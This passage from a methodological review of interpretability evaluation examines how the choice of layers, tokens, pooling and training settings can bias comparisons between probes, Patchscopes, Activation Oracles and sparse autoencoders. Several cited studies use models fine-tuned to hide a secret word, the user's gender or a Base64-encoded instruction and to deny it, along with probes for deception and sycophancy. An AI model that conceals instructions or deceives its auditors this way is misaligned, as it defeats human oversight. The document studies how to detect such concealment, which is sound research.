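Someone who tested only layer 6 might have concluded that the model could report little of what its activations contained. Rubin and colleagues point out that a weak score at one injection site does not show that the model is generally unable to locate the disturbance.

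Chance can't explain the difference between the two layers. The sweep covered five injection layers and five strengths, with 120 sets of sentences for each combination, and each set was tested nine times with a different sentence altered. Even if each set's nine trials counted as one, picking the best of 25 equally good settings would add about 9 points to an accuracy near 38 per cent. The model's accuracy rose by 52 points, and the same setting came out best each time the researchers used two of their three batches of data to choose it.

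But Rubin and colleagues recalculated $r_L$ and the concept directions for each layer, so $\alpha = 4$ adds a different vector at layer 0 than at layer 6. A disturbance at layer 0 also passes through six more layers before the probe reads its effects. The improvement may therefore come from a disturbance that is easier to detect, from the extra processing, or from both. The probe's own score rose by 16 points even though the probe read layer 24 both times.

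For this reason, the injection layer should be the same for both methods, while the probe's reading layer can be tuned separately. Rubin and colleagues use a common injection layer in their main comparison, but they chose that layer and the injection strength to maximise the released model's answer accuracy, which favours the model's answers over the probe. The probe had the advantage of training on 288 labelled trials in each round of cross-validation, while the model saw no examples. The experiment does not show that these advantages cancel out.

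In a supplementary analysis, the researchers chose the injection layer and strength separately for the probe and for the model's answers. This is a reasonable way to measure how well each can do under its best conditions. But the probe and the answers may then be responding to different disturbances, so the comparison does not show how much of the information about a given disturbance the model can report.

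The best reading layer also changed with training. In the untrained network, with injection at layer 0 and a strength of 2, the probe worked best at layer 60. The main analysis used layer 24 for every stage of training. Using the same layer makes the stages easier to compare, but it may underestimate how well a probe could perform at some of them.

### One probe chooses the layer for five

Choosing a layer separately for every method takes work, so researchers sometimes choose one using a single method and use it for all the others. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) did this when comparing five probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for detecting deception, high-stakes situations, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief).

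Two of the five were mass-mean probes. These take the average vector for examples with the behaviour, subtract the average for examples without it, and use the difference as the probe's direction:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

The other three used logistic regression. Within each group, the probes differed in how they combined tokens. Some used the last token, some averaged over tokens, and one logistic-regression probe learned how much weight to give each token.

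Bajwa and Poesio tried the mass-mean probe with averaged tokens at all 32 layers. They chose the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUC on the training data, then fitted all five probes there. They did not use the evaluation sets to choose the layer, so the choice could not inflate the reported scores. The tuning was still unequal, because the layer was best for the mass-mean probe and may have been poor for the other four. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge a mild bias towards mass-mean probes.

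The table gives the layers and the best AUC for each type of probe on data unlike the training set.

| Behaviour | Layer for detection | Best mass-mean probe | Best logistic-regression probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| High-stakes situations | 20 | 0.737 | 0.774 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 0.879 | 0.861 |

Logistic regression won on deception and high-stakes situations even though the layer was chosen using a mass-mean probe. A fairer choice of layer could not have reduced its lead on the data used for choosing, and probably would not have reduced it on the evaluation data. The mass-mean win on sycophancy is less secure, since a better layer could reverse its small lead of 0.018. But the winner there was the mass-mean probe that reads the last token, and the one used to choose the layer came last of the five, so any help the winner got from the rule was indirect.

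Bajwa and Poesio used the mass-mean probe to choose the layer because its direction has a simple formula and is quick to calculate. But they also plotted a logistic-regression curve across the layers as a check, and they could have used it to choose a separate layer for logistic regression with little extra work.

The choice of layer was also nearly arbitrary for deception. The mass-mean probe's AUC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, and it reached 1.000 at both 12 and 13. On role-playing dialogues, where the deception took a different form, the best of the five probes reached only 0.706 at layer 12. Layer 16 might have done better, but a layer sweep on the training data can't show this, because layers that perform equally well there can still differ on new data.

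The study also tested steering, which adds a probe's direction to the residual stream to push the model towards a behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio again used mass-mean directions to choose the layers, taking the five consecutive layers where these directions had the largest effect. These were layers 11 to 15 for deception and 6 to 10 for high-stakes situations and sycophancy. For the latter two behaviours, the best layer for detection was nine or ten layers after the last steered layer.

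The steering score compares the model's yes-or-no judgement of a transcript before and after steering. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the judgement moved by the usual difference between transcripts with and without the behaviour. On new high-stakes conversations at the highest steering strength, the mass-mean direction scored 1.34 and the two logistic-regression directions scored 0.68 and 0.32. Mass-mean also steered best on deception, but not on sycophancy.

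The researchers concluded that, for deception and high-stakes situations, logistic regression is better for detecting a behaviour and mass-mean is better for steering. The layer rule favoured mass-mean in both tests, which makes logistic regression's advantage in detection more convincing and mass-mean's advantage in steering less convincing. Mass-mean has a large lead in steering on high-stakes conversations, but only a test with layers chosen for each direction would show how much of that lead comes from the direction rather than the layer.

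### When any layer with the right answer counts

A method can also score higher if researchers count an item as correct when any of several layers gives the right answer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used this rule when they compared a Patchscope with a logistic-regression probe on 12 kinds of fact in the 28-layer model GPT-J.

The team tested every combination of source layer, from which they copied the vector, and target layer, where they inserted it. For a given source layer, they counted the Patchscope as correct if the next 20 generated tokens included the answer for at least one target layer. The probe made one prediction per source layer, which was correct only if its top-ranked answer was right. They averaged each method's accuracy over all source layers.

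The source layer could not be chosen for either method, so the comparison was equal in that respect. It was unequal in the target layer, because the Patchscope had 28 attempts for each fact and source layer while the probe had one.

This is a bigger advantage than choosing the best target layer on the test set. Let $c_i(\ell^*)$ be 1 if item $i$ is correct at target layer $\ell^*$ and 0 otherwise. Then

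$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\ell^*} c_i(\ell^*) \;\ge\; \max_{\ell^*} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i(\ell^*)$$

The left side is accuracy under the any-layer rule, and the right side is the accuracy of the best single target layer. If one layer answers only the first half of the items correctly and another only the second half, each has an accuracy of 50 per cent, but the rule gives 100. Selection optimism shrinks as the test set grows, but this gap would remain because the rule uses the right answer to choose a layer for each item. Someone using the Patchscope to find an unknown fact would get up to 28 different answers and no indication of which to believe.

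The Patchscope was significantly more accurate on six of the 12 tasks and significantly less accurate on one. The rule probably helped more on tasks with fewer plausible answers. In naming a substance's phase, the Patchscope scored 91.9 per cent and the probe 73.8 per cent. Most substances are solid, liquid or gas, and six independent random guesses among three options would include the right one 91 per cent of the time. Although the Patchscope's attempts were neither random nor independent, its high score is only weak evidence that the vector contained the answer.

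A method is less likely to find the right answer by luck when the answer is a company's chief executive. On that task, the Patchscope scored 47.8 per cent and the probe 5.0. The probe had a different handicap on such tasks, because it could choose only among answers in its training data, and six of the 12 tasks had fewer than 40 examples. Some of the Patchscope's lead may therefore reflect the probe's lack of data. Patchscopes have the advantage of needing no training examples, but that doesn't show that they read a vector more accurately.

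The any-layer rule is easier to defend if the question is whether the model can extract a fact from a vector at all, because one success could then be enough. But the second prompt might produce the right answer without help from the vector, so the researcher would need to know how often that happens over the same 28 attempts.

In another experiment, on how models build up descriptions of named people and things, Ghandeharioun and colleagues inserted each vector at the same layer it came from. This removes the search over target layers, but when the vector goes in at a late layer, the earlier layers have already processed the placeholder "x" that it replaces, and traces of the "x" may affect the generated text. The descriptions became less accurate after about the fifth layer, possibly because of this contamination, the researchers suggest. Lower accuracy at later layers may therefore come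 from where the vector was inserted rather than what it contained.

The any-layer rule was most generous in a test of two-step questions, such as who runs the company that created Visual Basic. The test had 46 questions for which Vicuna-13B could answer each step separately. The Patchscope counted as correct if any pair of source and target layers produced the answer. Vicuna-13B has 40 layers, so this allowed 1,600 attempts per question. The Patchscope reached 50 per cent. With one attempt per question, the model reached 19.57 per cent when it answered directly and 35.71 per cent when it was told to think step by step.

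Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this a proof of concept and say that it also relied on knowing how the questions were put together. The result shows that moving a vector to the right place can correct some of the model's errors, but not that a Patchscope would beat step-by-step prompting in practice, where a user must choose the pair of layers before knowing the answer. The researchers suggest that a system could learn where to insert the vector.

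## Choosing the token positions to read

After choosing a layer, a researcher still has to choose which tokens to read. A 200-token prompt has 200 vectors at each layer, which form 20,100 contiguous spans of one or more vectors. Researchers rarely try more than a few of these spans. They usually follow a convention or guess where the model stores the information, and the best choice can differ between methods.

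### From one token to the whole text

Probe studies often read the last token. In the language models they study, a token's vector can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole text. That vector may still omit information, because training rewards a model for carrying a fact forward only if the fact helps to predict later tokens.

With chat models, researchers sometimes read a special token instead, such as the marker that opens the assistant's turn. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) did so in one experiment because earlier work had found that models often store information about the assistant's persona there. A verbalizer can also read the whole sequence or a window of it, such as the last 50 tokens.

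A basic linear probe takes only one vector, so a researcher who wants it to use several tokens has to pool their vectors, for example by averaging them or taking the highest value in each dimension.

Averaging can bury a brief signal. Suppose a property raises a probe's score by $\delta$ on $m$ of a text's $T$ tokens, and each token's score also contains independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The ratios of signal to noise are

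$$\text{one token with the signal: } \frac{\delta}{\sigma} \qquad\quad \text{average of all tokens: } \frac{m\delta/T}{\sigma/\sqrt{T}} = \frac{m}{\sqrt{T}}\cdot\frac{\delta}{\sigma}$$

The average does better only if the property shows on more than $\sqrt{T}$ tokens (10 in a text of 100). Taking the highest score avoids this dilution, but the highest of 100 noisy scores averages about $2.5\,\sigma$ even when the property is absent, so only a strong signal stands out. Noise in real texts isn't independent from token to token, but the example shows why no pooling rule suits every property.

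Reading more tokens also makes it easier for a verbalizer to reconstruct the text. Each vector initially represents its own token, and traces of that token often survive into later layers. A verbalizer that reads 50 neighbouring vectors may recover the words and then answer as any reader of the text would. Researchers call this text inversion. Even a correct answer then doesn't show that reading the activations revealed anything that wasn't in the text.

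Karvonen and colleagues included only one vector in two-thirds of their classification training examples, because an oracle with the full sequence could have solved many of those tasks by text inversion. They also varied the position of that vector by a few tokens, after finding that an oracle trained on a fixed position generalized poorly. An oracle can therefore be at a disadvantage at an unfamiliar position, just as it can at an unfamiliar layer.

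One AObench test from Bauer and colleagues checks for text inversion directly. The oracle reads activations from identical tokens that followed different earlier text. If it only reconstructs those tokens, its answers will be the same in both cases.

### Three models with secrets

Three of the four main tests of Activation Oracles use models that Cywiński and colleagues trained to keep a secret:

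- **Taboo.** The model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. The word appears in neither the prompt nor the training data.
- **User Gender.** The model answers as though the user were a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denies knowing the user's gender.
- **Secret Side Constraint.** The prompt includes an instruction in Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. The model obeys the instruction but does not reveal it.

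The first two models are fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B, and the third is a fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B. Karvonen and colleagues prompted each model to reveal the secret it had learned to keep, then asked an oracle about the activations. On Taboo, the oracle was right 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best white-box baseline. On the side-constraint task, it scored 59 per cent against 52. On User Gender, it scored 97 per cent, the highest of the white-box methods.

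The strongest baselines used the logit lens for Taboo and the side constraint, and a sparse autoencoder for User Gender. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a vector as a much longer list of feature values, most of them zero. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognizable concept.

Karvonen and colleagues took the scores for these baselines from Cywiński and colleagues, who had tuned their methods' settings on validation prompts, so nobody can accuse the oracle's developers of neglecting to tune the competing methods. But the two teams' procedures differed in several ways besides the method, and these differences may also have affected the scores.

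### What the borrowed baselines read

Cywiński and colleagues used one layer per task for all the lens and autoencoder methods. They chose the tokens to suit each secret.

| Task | Layer | Reason for the layer | Tokens | Reason for the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | 32 | Chosen empirically | The two tokens that open the assistant's turn | Models often store information about the assistant there |
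| User Gender | 23 | Chosen empirically | First-person pronouns in the user's prompt | A hypothesis that the model represents the user's gender there |
| Side constraint | 50 | The only layer with a public autoencoder | The Base64 text | These tokens contain the encoded instruction |

On Taboo, this tuning favoured the baseline. The lens read tokens and a layer that the researchers had picked for the task (layer 32 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B, about three-quarters of the way through), while the oracle read the whole sequence at its default depth of 50 per cent. Unequal choice of layers and tokens therefore can't explain the oracle's 17-point lead.

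On the side-constraint task, the logit lens also used layer 50, even though it doesn't need an autoencoder. The oracle led by only 7 points, and choosing a different layer for the lens might have reduced that lead. But the oracle used its default depth, so tuning might have helped it too.

The earlier paper *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) introduced a version of the Taboo test. It also applied its lens at layer 32, but averaged each vocabulary token's probability over the model's whole response. Averaging over the whole response suits one that contains hints, because the model needs the secret word to produce them. It may suit a refusal less well. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse a direct demand without using its secret, so the secret may leave no trace in the activations.

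### Other differences between the oracle and the baselines

The oracle guessed the secret directly, but the lens only produced a list of top-ranked tokens, which Cywiński and colleagues gave to a second language model, the auditor, to make the guess. They chose an auditor smaller than the model under study to imitate the problem of overseeing a more capable system. On Taboo, the auditor was Gemma 3 4B, which received 100 tokens and had one guess.

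The 4 per cent score therefore depends on the auditor as well as the lens. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that their small auditors do poorly when given a lot of information, and that a person or a stronger model could filter it easily. A better auditor might raise the baseline with the same layer and tokens, although it couldn't help much when the secret word was missing from the list.

The choice of auditor may matter even more on the side-constraint task. Cywiński and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B as the auditor because it can't decode Base64 and so couldn't read the secret straight from the prompt. But the oracle is a fine-tuned copy of Llama 3.3 70B, which could already decode some Base64 before it was trained to keep secrets. The oracle also read activations from the whole prompt, including the encoded instruction, so it may have reconstructed the Base64 string and decoded it.

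Karvonen and colleagues state that none of the secrets can be recovered from the prompt alone. That is true of Taboo and User Gender, but the side-constraint prompt contains the secret in encoded form. Some of the 59 per cent may therefore come from text inversion, which the baseline's auditor could not have used in the same way.

As a control, Cywiński and colleagues gave the auditor lens and autoencoder results from the original models, which had nothing to conceal. These results did not help the auditor guess the secret, except on the side-constraint task, where the original model's ability to decode Base64 provided a weak signal. The same control would be informative for the oracle. If the oracle could name the instruction from the original Llama's activations, its score would be little evidence that it can read what a secretive model conceals.

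Scoring on the side-constraint task favoured the baseline. Its auditor made five guesses and only the best one counted, whereas Karvonen and colleagues describe asking the oracle a single question. A grader rated how close each guess was to the true instruction, so the 52 per cent is a best-of-five similarity score, not the share of instructions the auditor got exactly right.

The Taboo scores may also come from different sets of models. Cywiński and colleagues averaged their scores over three models, whose secret words were "gold", "moon" and "flag", while Karvonen and colleagues describe a set of 20. Some words may be easier to recover than others.

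How a model was trained on its secret also affects the results. In an earlier draft of their paper, Cywiński and colleagues had trained the Taboo models without mixing in unrelated conversations, and white-box methods worked unrealistically well. They later added ten times as many unrelated examples as examples involving the secret. On the revised models, nearly all their methods were ineffective when they demanded the word in the prompt. The oracle's 21 per cent is impressive given those results, but the lens's 4 per cent comes from one difficult version of the task and doesn't measure how well it reads secrets in general.

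In their study, Cywiński and colleagues tried to make the methods differ only in the information that reached the auditor. Comparisons that borrow their scores are no longer controlled in this way when the new method has no separate auditor. The Taboo lead is large enough that the oracle probably did read these models better than the lens and its small auditor combined. The side-constraint lead is too small, and the procedures too different, to show which method reads activations better.

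### One token instead of the whole sequence

Karvonen and colleagues also tested how much the oracle's own score depends on the choice of tokens. For each task, they compared the full sequence with a single token where they expected the relevant information to be concentrated. This token was the marker that opens the assistant's turn for Taboo and User Gender, and the last token of the tag around the encoded instruction for the side constraint.

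Reading the full sequence worked better than reading one token on every task except Taboo, where one token was noticeably better. The clearest example is an oracle trained only on questions about system prompts (a model's standing instructions), which scored 4.4 per cent on Taboo with the full sequence and 21.6 per cent with one token. This 17-point gain is as large as the main oracle's lead over the logit lens.

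Most of a change this large probably comes from tuning rather than luck. Even if the 20 Taboo models counted as only 20 independent trials, picking the better of two equally good inputs would raise an accuracy of 20 per cent by about 5 percentage points on average.

It isn't immediately clear which input produced the 21 per cent in the main comparison. Karvonen and colleagues state in the main text that they used the full sequence for all three secret-keeping tasks, but they write in an appendix that they got their best Taboo results from the assistant marker. Both statements can be true if the appendix describes the best input they found and the main comparison uses a common default.

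Another result supports this interpretation. Karvonen and colleagues report that, in the main comparison, the oracle trained only on system-prompt questions was within the standard error of the best white-box baseline on all three tasks. On Taboo, that baseline scored 4 per cent, while the oracle scored 4.4 per cent with full-sequence input and 21.6 per cent with single-token input, so only the full-sequence score is consistent with the report.

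| Score | Method | Task | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Logit lens with auditor | Taboo | The two tokens that open the assistant's turn |
| 21% | Oracle with full training | Taboo | Whole sequence |
| 4.4% | Oracle trained on system-prompt questions only | Taboo | Whole sequence |
| 21.6% | Oracle trained on system-prompt questions only | Taboo | Assistant marker |
| 52% | Logit lens with auditor | Side constraint | Base64 text |
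| 59% | Oracle with full training | Side constraint | Whole sequence |
| 97.0% | Oracle with full training | User Gender | Whole sequence |
| 99.5% | Oracle with full training | User Gender | Last 10 tokens |

The main comparison therefore understates how well the oracle could do on Taboo with better-chosen tokens. Bauer and colleagues report a single-token accuracy of 46.6 per cent on their version of the task, although their set-up may differ too much for a direct comparison.

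The token choice also affects a second claim, that more varied training makes a better oracle. When both oracles read the full sequence, the fully trained one scored 21 per cent on Taboo and the narrow one scored 4.4 per cent. But the narrow oracle matched that 21 per cent when it read only the assistant marker. Varied training may therefore have helped the oracle partly by training it to find the relevant vector among many irrelevant ones. The fully trained oracle also improved with a single token, so it may still score higher when both read the marker, but probably not five times higher.

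Karvonen and colleagues note that they trained the narrow oracle on a mixture of short and full-length inputs, whereas Pan and colleagues had used only full sequences. The benefit of reading one token might therefore not carry over to a verbalizer that never saw single tokens in training.

The User Gender result is less certain. Reading only the last 10 tokens raised the score by 2.5 points, but Cywiński and colleagues' evaluation set has 100 different prompts for this task, which gives a standard error of about 1.7 points at 97 per cent accuracy. If the researchers tried several windows before choosing 10 tokens, chance could explain much of the gain.

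An auditor without known answers may be unable to tune the token choice, and in that case Karvonen and colleagues recommend the full sequence as the simplest option. The baselines also depend on prior knowledge. Cywiński and colleagues read first-person pronouns because they knew that the secret concerned the user. Someone who didn't know what kind of secret to look for would have no reason to choose those tokens.

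### How many tokens an oracle needs to beat a reader

Reading too few tokens can put an oracle at a disadvantage when it is compared with black-box questioning. Bauer and colleagues showed this on a task about backtracking, the point where a model stops and revises its reasoning. They asked the original oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack and scored its explanations for correctness out of 5.

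The oracle averaged 1.26 when it read only the final token's activation and 2.10 when it read activations from the last 50 tokens. In the black-box baseline, Qwen3-8B read the full text and answered the same question. The oracle matched this baseline at about 20 tokens and passed it at 50.

A researcher who tested only the final token would therefore conclude that reading activations is worse than asking the model, while one who tested 50 tokens would conclude the opposite. Bauer and colleagues argue that the reason for backtracking is often spread across tens of tokens, so a single vector may not contain it. They advise researchers to try several window lengths when comparing an oracle with a text-only baseline, and use at least 20 tokens by default in AObench.

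This advice corrects a bias against the oracle, but following it only for the oracle could bias the comparison in its favor. The score rose steeply as the window grew, so the result at 50 tokens does not appear to come from a lucky choice of window. Still, the oracle was tested with several windows and the questioner with only one prompt.

A researcher can tune how much text she gives a black-box questioner, just as she tunes the oracle's activation window. She could try the last 50 tokens, the last 200 and the entire text, and choose among them on the same validation examples she uses for the oracle. The entire text isn't necessarily best, because a model may find the relevant step more easily in a short excerpt. If she also tries several questions with the oracle, she should try as many with the questioner.

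Showing the questioner only the 50 tokens whose activations the oracle reads would instead help estimate how much of the oracle's score could come from text inversion. The inputs would still differ, because those 50 activations can also carry information from earlier in the text. If the oracle did better than a questioner with the same 50 tokens but no better than one with the full text, it might simply be using that earlier information.

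The oracle and the questioner also differ in training, because the questioner is an ordinary copy of Qwen3-8B. In an early experiment, Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the same objective as the oracle but gave it the preceding text instead of activations. Because it was a copy of the same model, it could compute those activations itself. It performed about as well as the oracle, but they are too unsure of the result to present it as strong evidence. If the result held up, the oracle's advantage over ordinary questioning would come mainly from training.

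Bauer and colleagues also observed that false details in the oracle's answers (hallucinations) decreased roughly in line with the increase in the number of activations it read. They suggest that the relevant information may be spread over many vectors. Text inversion could also contribute, because an oracle that can reconstruct more of the text would guess less. Fewer errors might be useful to an auditor in either case, but only the first explanation would show that the oracle gets more from the activations than the text.

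### Pooling tokens for one method but not the other

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a case where a new method appeared to improve on its rivals because it could use more tokens. They tested whether probes work better on a sparse autoencoder's features than on the original activations. Their main experiments used 113 yes-or-no classification datasets and the last token's activations from Gemma 2 9B.

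The autoencoder probe was a logistic regression fitted to the features whose average values differed most between the two classes, typically 16 or 128 of them. The baselines were five standard classifiers, including logistic regression, that used the original vectors. When the probe and the baselines read only the last token, the probe won on 2.2 per cent of datasets.

An earlier study by researchers at Anthropic was more favourable to autoencoders. It pooled across tokens by taking each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, and it applied the same rule to each dimension of the original activations for the baseline. The rule does not suit the two methods equally well, so applying it to both is not equal treatment.

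An autoencoder feature becomes positive when its concept appears, so its highest value shows how strongly the concept appeared at any point. A single dimension of the original vector usually has no such meaning. If $R$ is a rotation, as in the example of two layers with the same information, then

$$\max_t\,(R h_t) \ne R\,\max_t\,(h_t)$$

in general, where the maximum is taken separately in each dimension. Rotating the vectors therefore changes which information survives the pooling. An average doesn't have this problem. Kantamneni and colleagues confirmed that taking the maximum works poorly on the original activations.

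They next gave the autoencoder probes this kind of pooling while the baselines still read only the last token. The autoencoder's win rate rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. The baselines won on most datasets, but the increase could have persuaded a researcher that autoencoders were useful for information spread over several tokens.

The baselines then got a pooling method that suited them. It uses two learned vectors, $q$ and $v$:

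$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(h_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{h_t\cdot q}}{\sum_u e^{h_u \cdot q}}$$

The vector $v$ scores each token, as an ordinary probe does. The vector $q$ sets each token's weight $a_t$, and the weights add up to 1. If $q$ is zero, the formula gives a plain average of the scores. If one token's product with $q$ is far larger than the others, nearly all the weight goes to that token. The probe can therefore learn from labelled examples whether to read one token or many.

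When last-token or pooled versions were selected by validation score for both the autoencoder and the competing methods, the autoencoder's win rate fell to 8.7 per cent. More than half of its apparent success had come from reading more tokens than the other methods.

| Autoencoder probe | Baselines | Datasets where the autoencoder won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Highest value over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
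| Last token or pooled | Last token or pooled by attention | 8.7% |

These percentages probably represent few datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues ran the pooling experiment on a random sample of 60, but all three figures fit a total of 46, so 2.2, 19.6 and 8.7 per cent would be 1, 9 and 4 wins. If so, the fall from 19.6 to 8.7 per cent came from only five datasets, and the difference between 8.7 and 2.2 per cent is three datasets, too few to show that pooling helps autoencoders more than it helps baselines.

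Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 because the baselines performed best there. This gave the baselines an advantage, since the autoencoder probes might have done better at a different layer. The team did search many autoencoders and numbers of features to find autoencoder probes that worked well. They also mention another group's finding that autoencoder probes reading several tokens beat baselines on safety-related datasets, but that group had compared them only with single-token probes. Kantamneni and colleagues recommend putting as much effort into optimizing baselines as into the new method.

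## Choosing regularization, training settings, question wording and thresholds

Two researchers can read activations from the same tokens at the same layer and still get different scores. One may have used a weaker penalty on large weights, a different learning rate, a better-worded question or a different threshold between "yes" and "no".

### What the penalty on a probe's weights does

A logistic-regression probe gives example $i$, with vector $x_i$, the score $z_i = w \cdot x_i + b$. The label $y_i$ is 1 if the property is present and 0 if not. Training looks for the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimize

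$$\mathcal{L}(w,b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ln(1+e^{z_i}) - y_i z_i\right] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The sum is small when positive examples score high and negative ones score low. The last term, the L2 penalty, grows with the squared weights, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

The penalty matters most when there are few labeled examples and the vectors have many dimensions. With $n$ examples and at least $n-1$ dimensions, some set of weights nearly always separates the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. Without a penalty, the loss then has no minimum, because doubling the weights of a perfect separator always lowers it. With a penalty, increasing a weight helps only if it reduces the loss by more than it increases the penalty, so a feature that helps with just one or two examples gets a small weight.

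Suppose a probe is trained on ten true and ten false statements. Feature A is +1 for nine of the true statements and −1 for nine of the false ones, but has the wrong sign for the other two. Feature B is unrelated to truth. It is +2 in 10% of all statements, −2 in another 10% and 0 in the rest. In this training set, B happens to be +2 for the true statement where A has the wrong sign, −2 for the false statement where A has the wrong sign, and 0 for the other 18. The chance of this is about 1 in 5,600 for a single feature, but among 4,000 independent features like B, the chance that at least one has this pattern is about even.

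With just these two features, the probe comes out as follows.

| $\lambda$ | Weight on A | Weight on B | Training accuracy | Accuracy on new statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.01 | 2.48 | 100% | 82% |
| 0.05 | 1.83 | 1.29 | 100% | 82% |
| 0.1 | 1.38 | 0.85 | 100% | 82% |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 90% | 90% |

With $\lambda$ below about 0.21, the probe uses B to classify the two atypical statements correctly, but then misclassifies new statements where B points the other way. The default in the scikit-learn library is equivalent to $\lambda = 1/n$, which is 0.05 here. A researcher who kept that default would report 82 per cent accuracy for a method that can reach 90. A validation set of 100 statements would almost certainly reveal the problem, because the weakly and strongly penalized probes disagree on about ten of them, and the weakly penalized probe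 is wrong on about nine of those ten.

### A study that tuned the penalty for both sides

In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's activations carry information about story events it has not yet written. Four models wrote 500 stories each, and another language model marked the main events and labelled each one as a change in a character's mind, in a relationship or in the outside world. The researchers trained probes on the activations at the end of each event to predict the labels of later events. The competing predictors used only a 3,072-number embedding of the text up to the same point.

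There were so few examples for vectors of this length that a text predictor without a penalty could have fitted almost any labels. Based on the average number of events per story, the 300 training stories by OLMo, one of the four models, supplied about 2,700 examples for predicting the next event and 1,500 for the fifth event ahead.

For every probe and text predictor, Jung and colleagues tried $\lambda$ at 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 and kept the value that worked best on 100 validation stories. They also rescaled each feature to the same spread before fitting, so that a given $\lambda$ had a similar effect everywhere. Without rescaling, multiplying all activations by 10 lets the weights shrink to a tenth, which cuts the penalty to a hundredth. Along the directions they later used for steering, the typical variation was 1.69 in OLMo and 0.045 in Gemma, so a fixed $\lambda$ on the raw activations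 would have penalized a probe along Gemma's direction about 1,400 times as heavily as one along OLMo's.

The metric was average precision, which depends only on how a method ranks the cases. Uninformative predictions score roughly equal to the share of positive cases. For the next event, the probes beat the better of two main text predictors by 0.041 to 0.090, depending on the model. From the second event onwards, the probes did not significantly beat both predictors at once. If the text predictors had overfitted, the probes might have kept a lead on these later events too, making it seem that the models held information about them beyond what the text reveals.

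Only the probes involved a choice of layer, which the researchers made from between 40 and 64 candidates using validation data. The text baseline had a slight advantage too, because the probes were compared with whichever text predictor did better on the test data. Another text predictor, which read only the last three sentences, predicted the next event better than both main ones for three of the four models, but still did worse than the probes. Tuning this baseline therefore involved choosing how much text to embed as well as the penalty.

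### Learning rates and injection layers

Training a verbalizer involves more settings, and testing each new value requires another training run. Karvonen and colleagues used several kinds of evidence to choose the settings for their Activation Oracles.

| Setting | Options compared | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, open models | Six | Scores on four benchmarks that also appear in the results |
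| Injection layer, open models | First or second | Training loss, and three evaluations that also appear in the results |
| Learning rate, Claude Haiku 3.5 | Several | Data resembling the training data, and evaluations absent from the results |
| Mix of training datasets | Not tuned extensively | Initial values |
| Oracle's question, secret-keeping tasks | Two per task | Separate validation prompts |

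The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. The researchers varied it from 0.000001 to 0.0003 for two oracles that read Gemma 2 9B, one trained on the full training mixture and one trained only on questions about system prompts. The oracle trained on the full mixture was stable below the highest rate, but the narrowly trained one scored 91 per cent on User Gender at its best rate and 65 per cent at its second best.

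Chance variation in the test items can't explain a difference of 26 points, because picking the best of six equally good rates on 100 prompts would add about 5 points. But if the narrow oracle's training is unstable, two runs at the same rate might also differ greatly. Only repeated runs would separate the effect of the rate from that instability.

The sweep shows that the apparent benefit of varied training depends on the narrow oracle's learning rate. The fully trained oracle scored 97 per cent on User Gender, 6 points more than the narrow oracle at its best rate and 32 more than at its second best. Using a single rate for both oracles is fair only if it suits the more sensitive one. The full mixture's low sensitivity is still a real advantage, because an auditor who doesn't know the secret can't tell which learning rate recovers it.

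The injection layer made less difference, changing the Llama oracle's scores by 1 to 11 per cent. For the open models, training changed only a small set of added weights. Karvonen and colleagues had suspected that, with this kind of training, activations would be harder to integrate after the first layer than after the second. For Claude Haiku 3.5, they retrained all the weights and injected activations at the first layer. The better layer may therefore depend on how the oracle is trained, so a value tuned for one oracle is not a neutral default for another.

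Karvonen and colleagues chose the rate for their Claude Haiku oracle using evaluations other than the reported tasks. This oracle was more sensitive to the rate than the open ones, and its scores on yes-or-no and open-ended questions sometimes moved in opposite directions as the rate changed. The chosen rate was not the best for classification, which they give as the reason for the oracle's rather low classification scores. They expect their main findings to hold at other rates. Because the rate was not chosen on the reported tasks, that choice did not inflate the oracle's scores, but anyone who compares them with another method's best score will underrate the oracle.

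Bauer and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 for every training recipe they compared. Karvonen and colleagues had picked that rate for the original recipe, so any bias probably favoured the original. The new recipe still scored 0.435 on AObench, against 0.244 for the original, and tuning the rate separately for each recipe might have widened the gap.

### How strongly to inject an activation

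The original oracle formula gives the injected activation the same length as the vector already at the placeholder. A multiplier $c$ turns this into a setting:

$$h_i' = h_i + c\,\lVert h_i\rVert \cdot \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

Transformer layers usually rescale their inputs, so direction matters more than length. If $h_i$ and $v_i$ are at right angles, the cosine of the angle between the result and the injected activation is $c/\sqrt{1+c^2}$. This cosine rises from 0.71 at $c=1$ to 0.89 at $c=2$, and a value of 1 would mean that the two point the same way.

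Bauer and colleagues doubled the strength in their final recipe. The overall gain on AObench was small, but the score for avoiding false details rose from 79 to 85 per cent. They suggest that language models tend to spread their attention fairly evenly over tokens, so a single activation needs extra weight for an answer to depend on it. They appear to have chosen the strength on the same benchmark they used to measure the gain, which may slightly exaggerate the gain.

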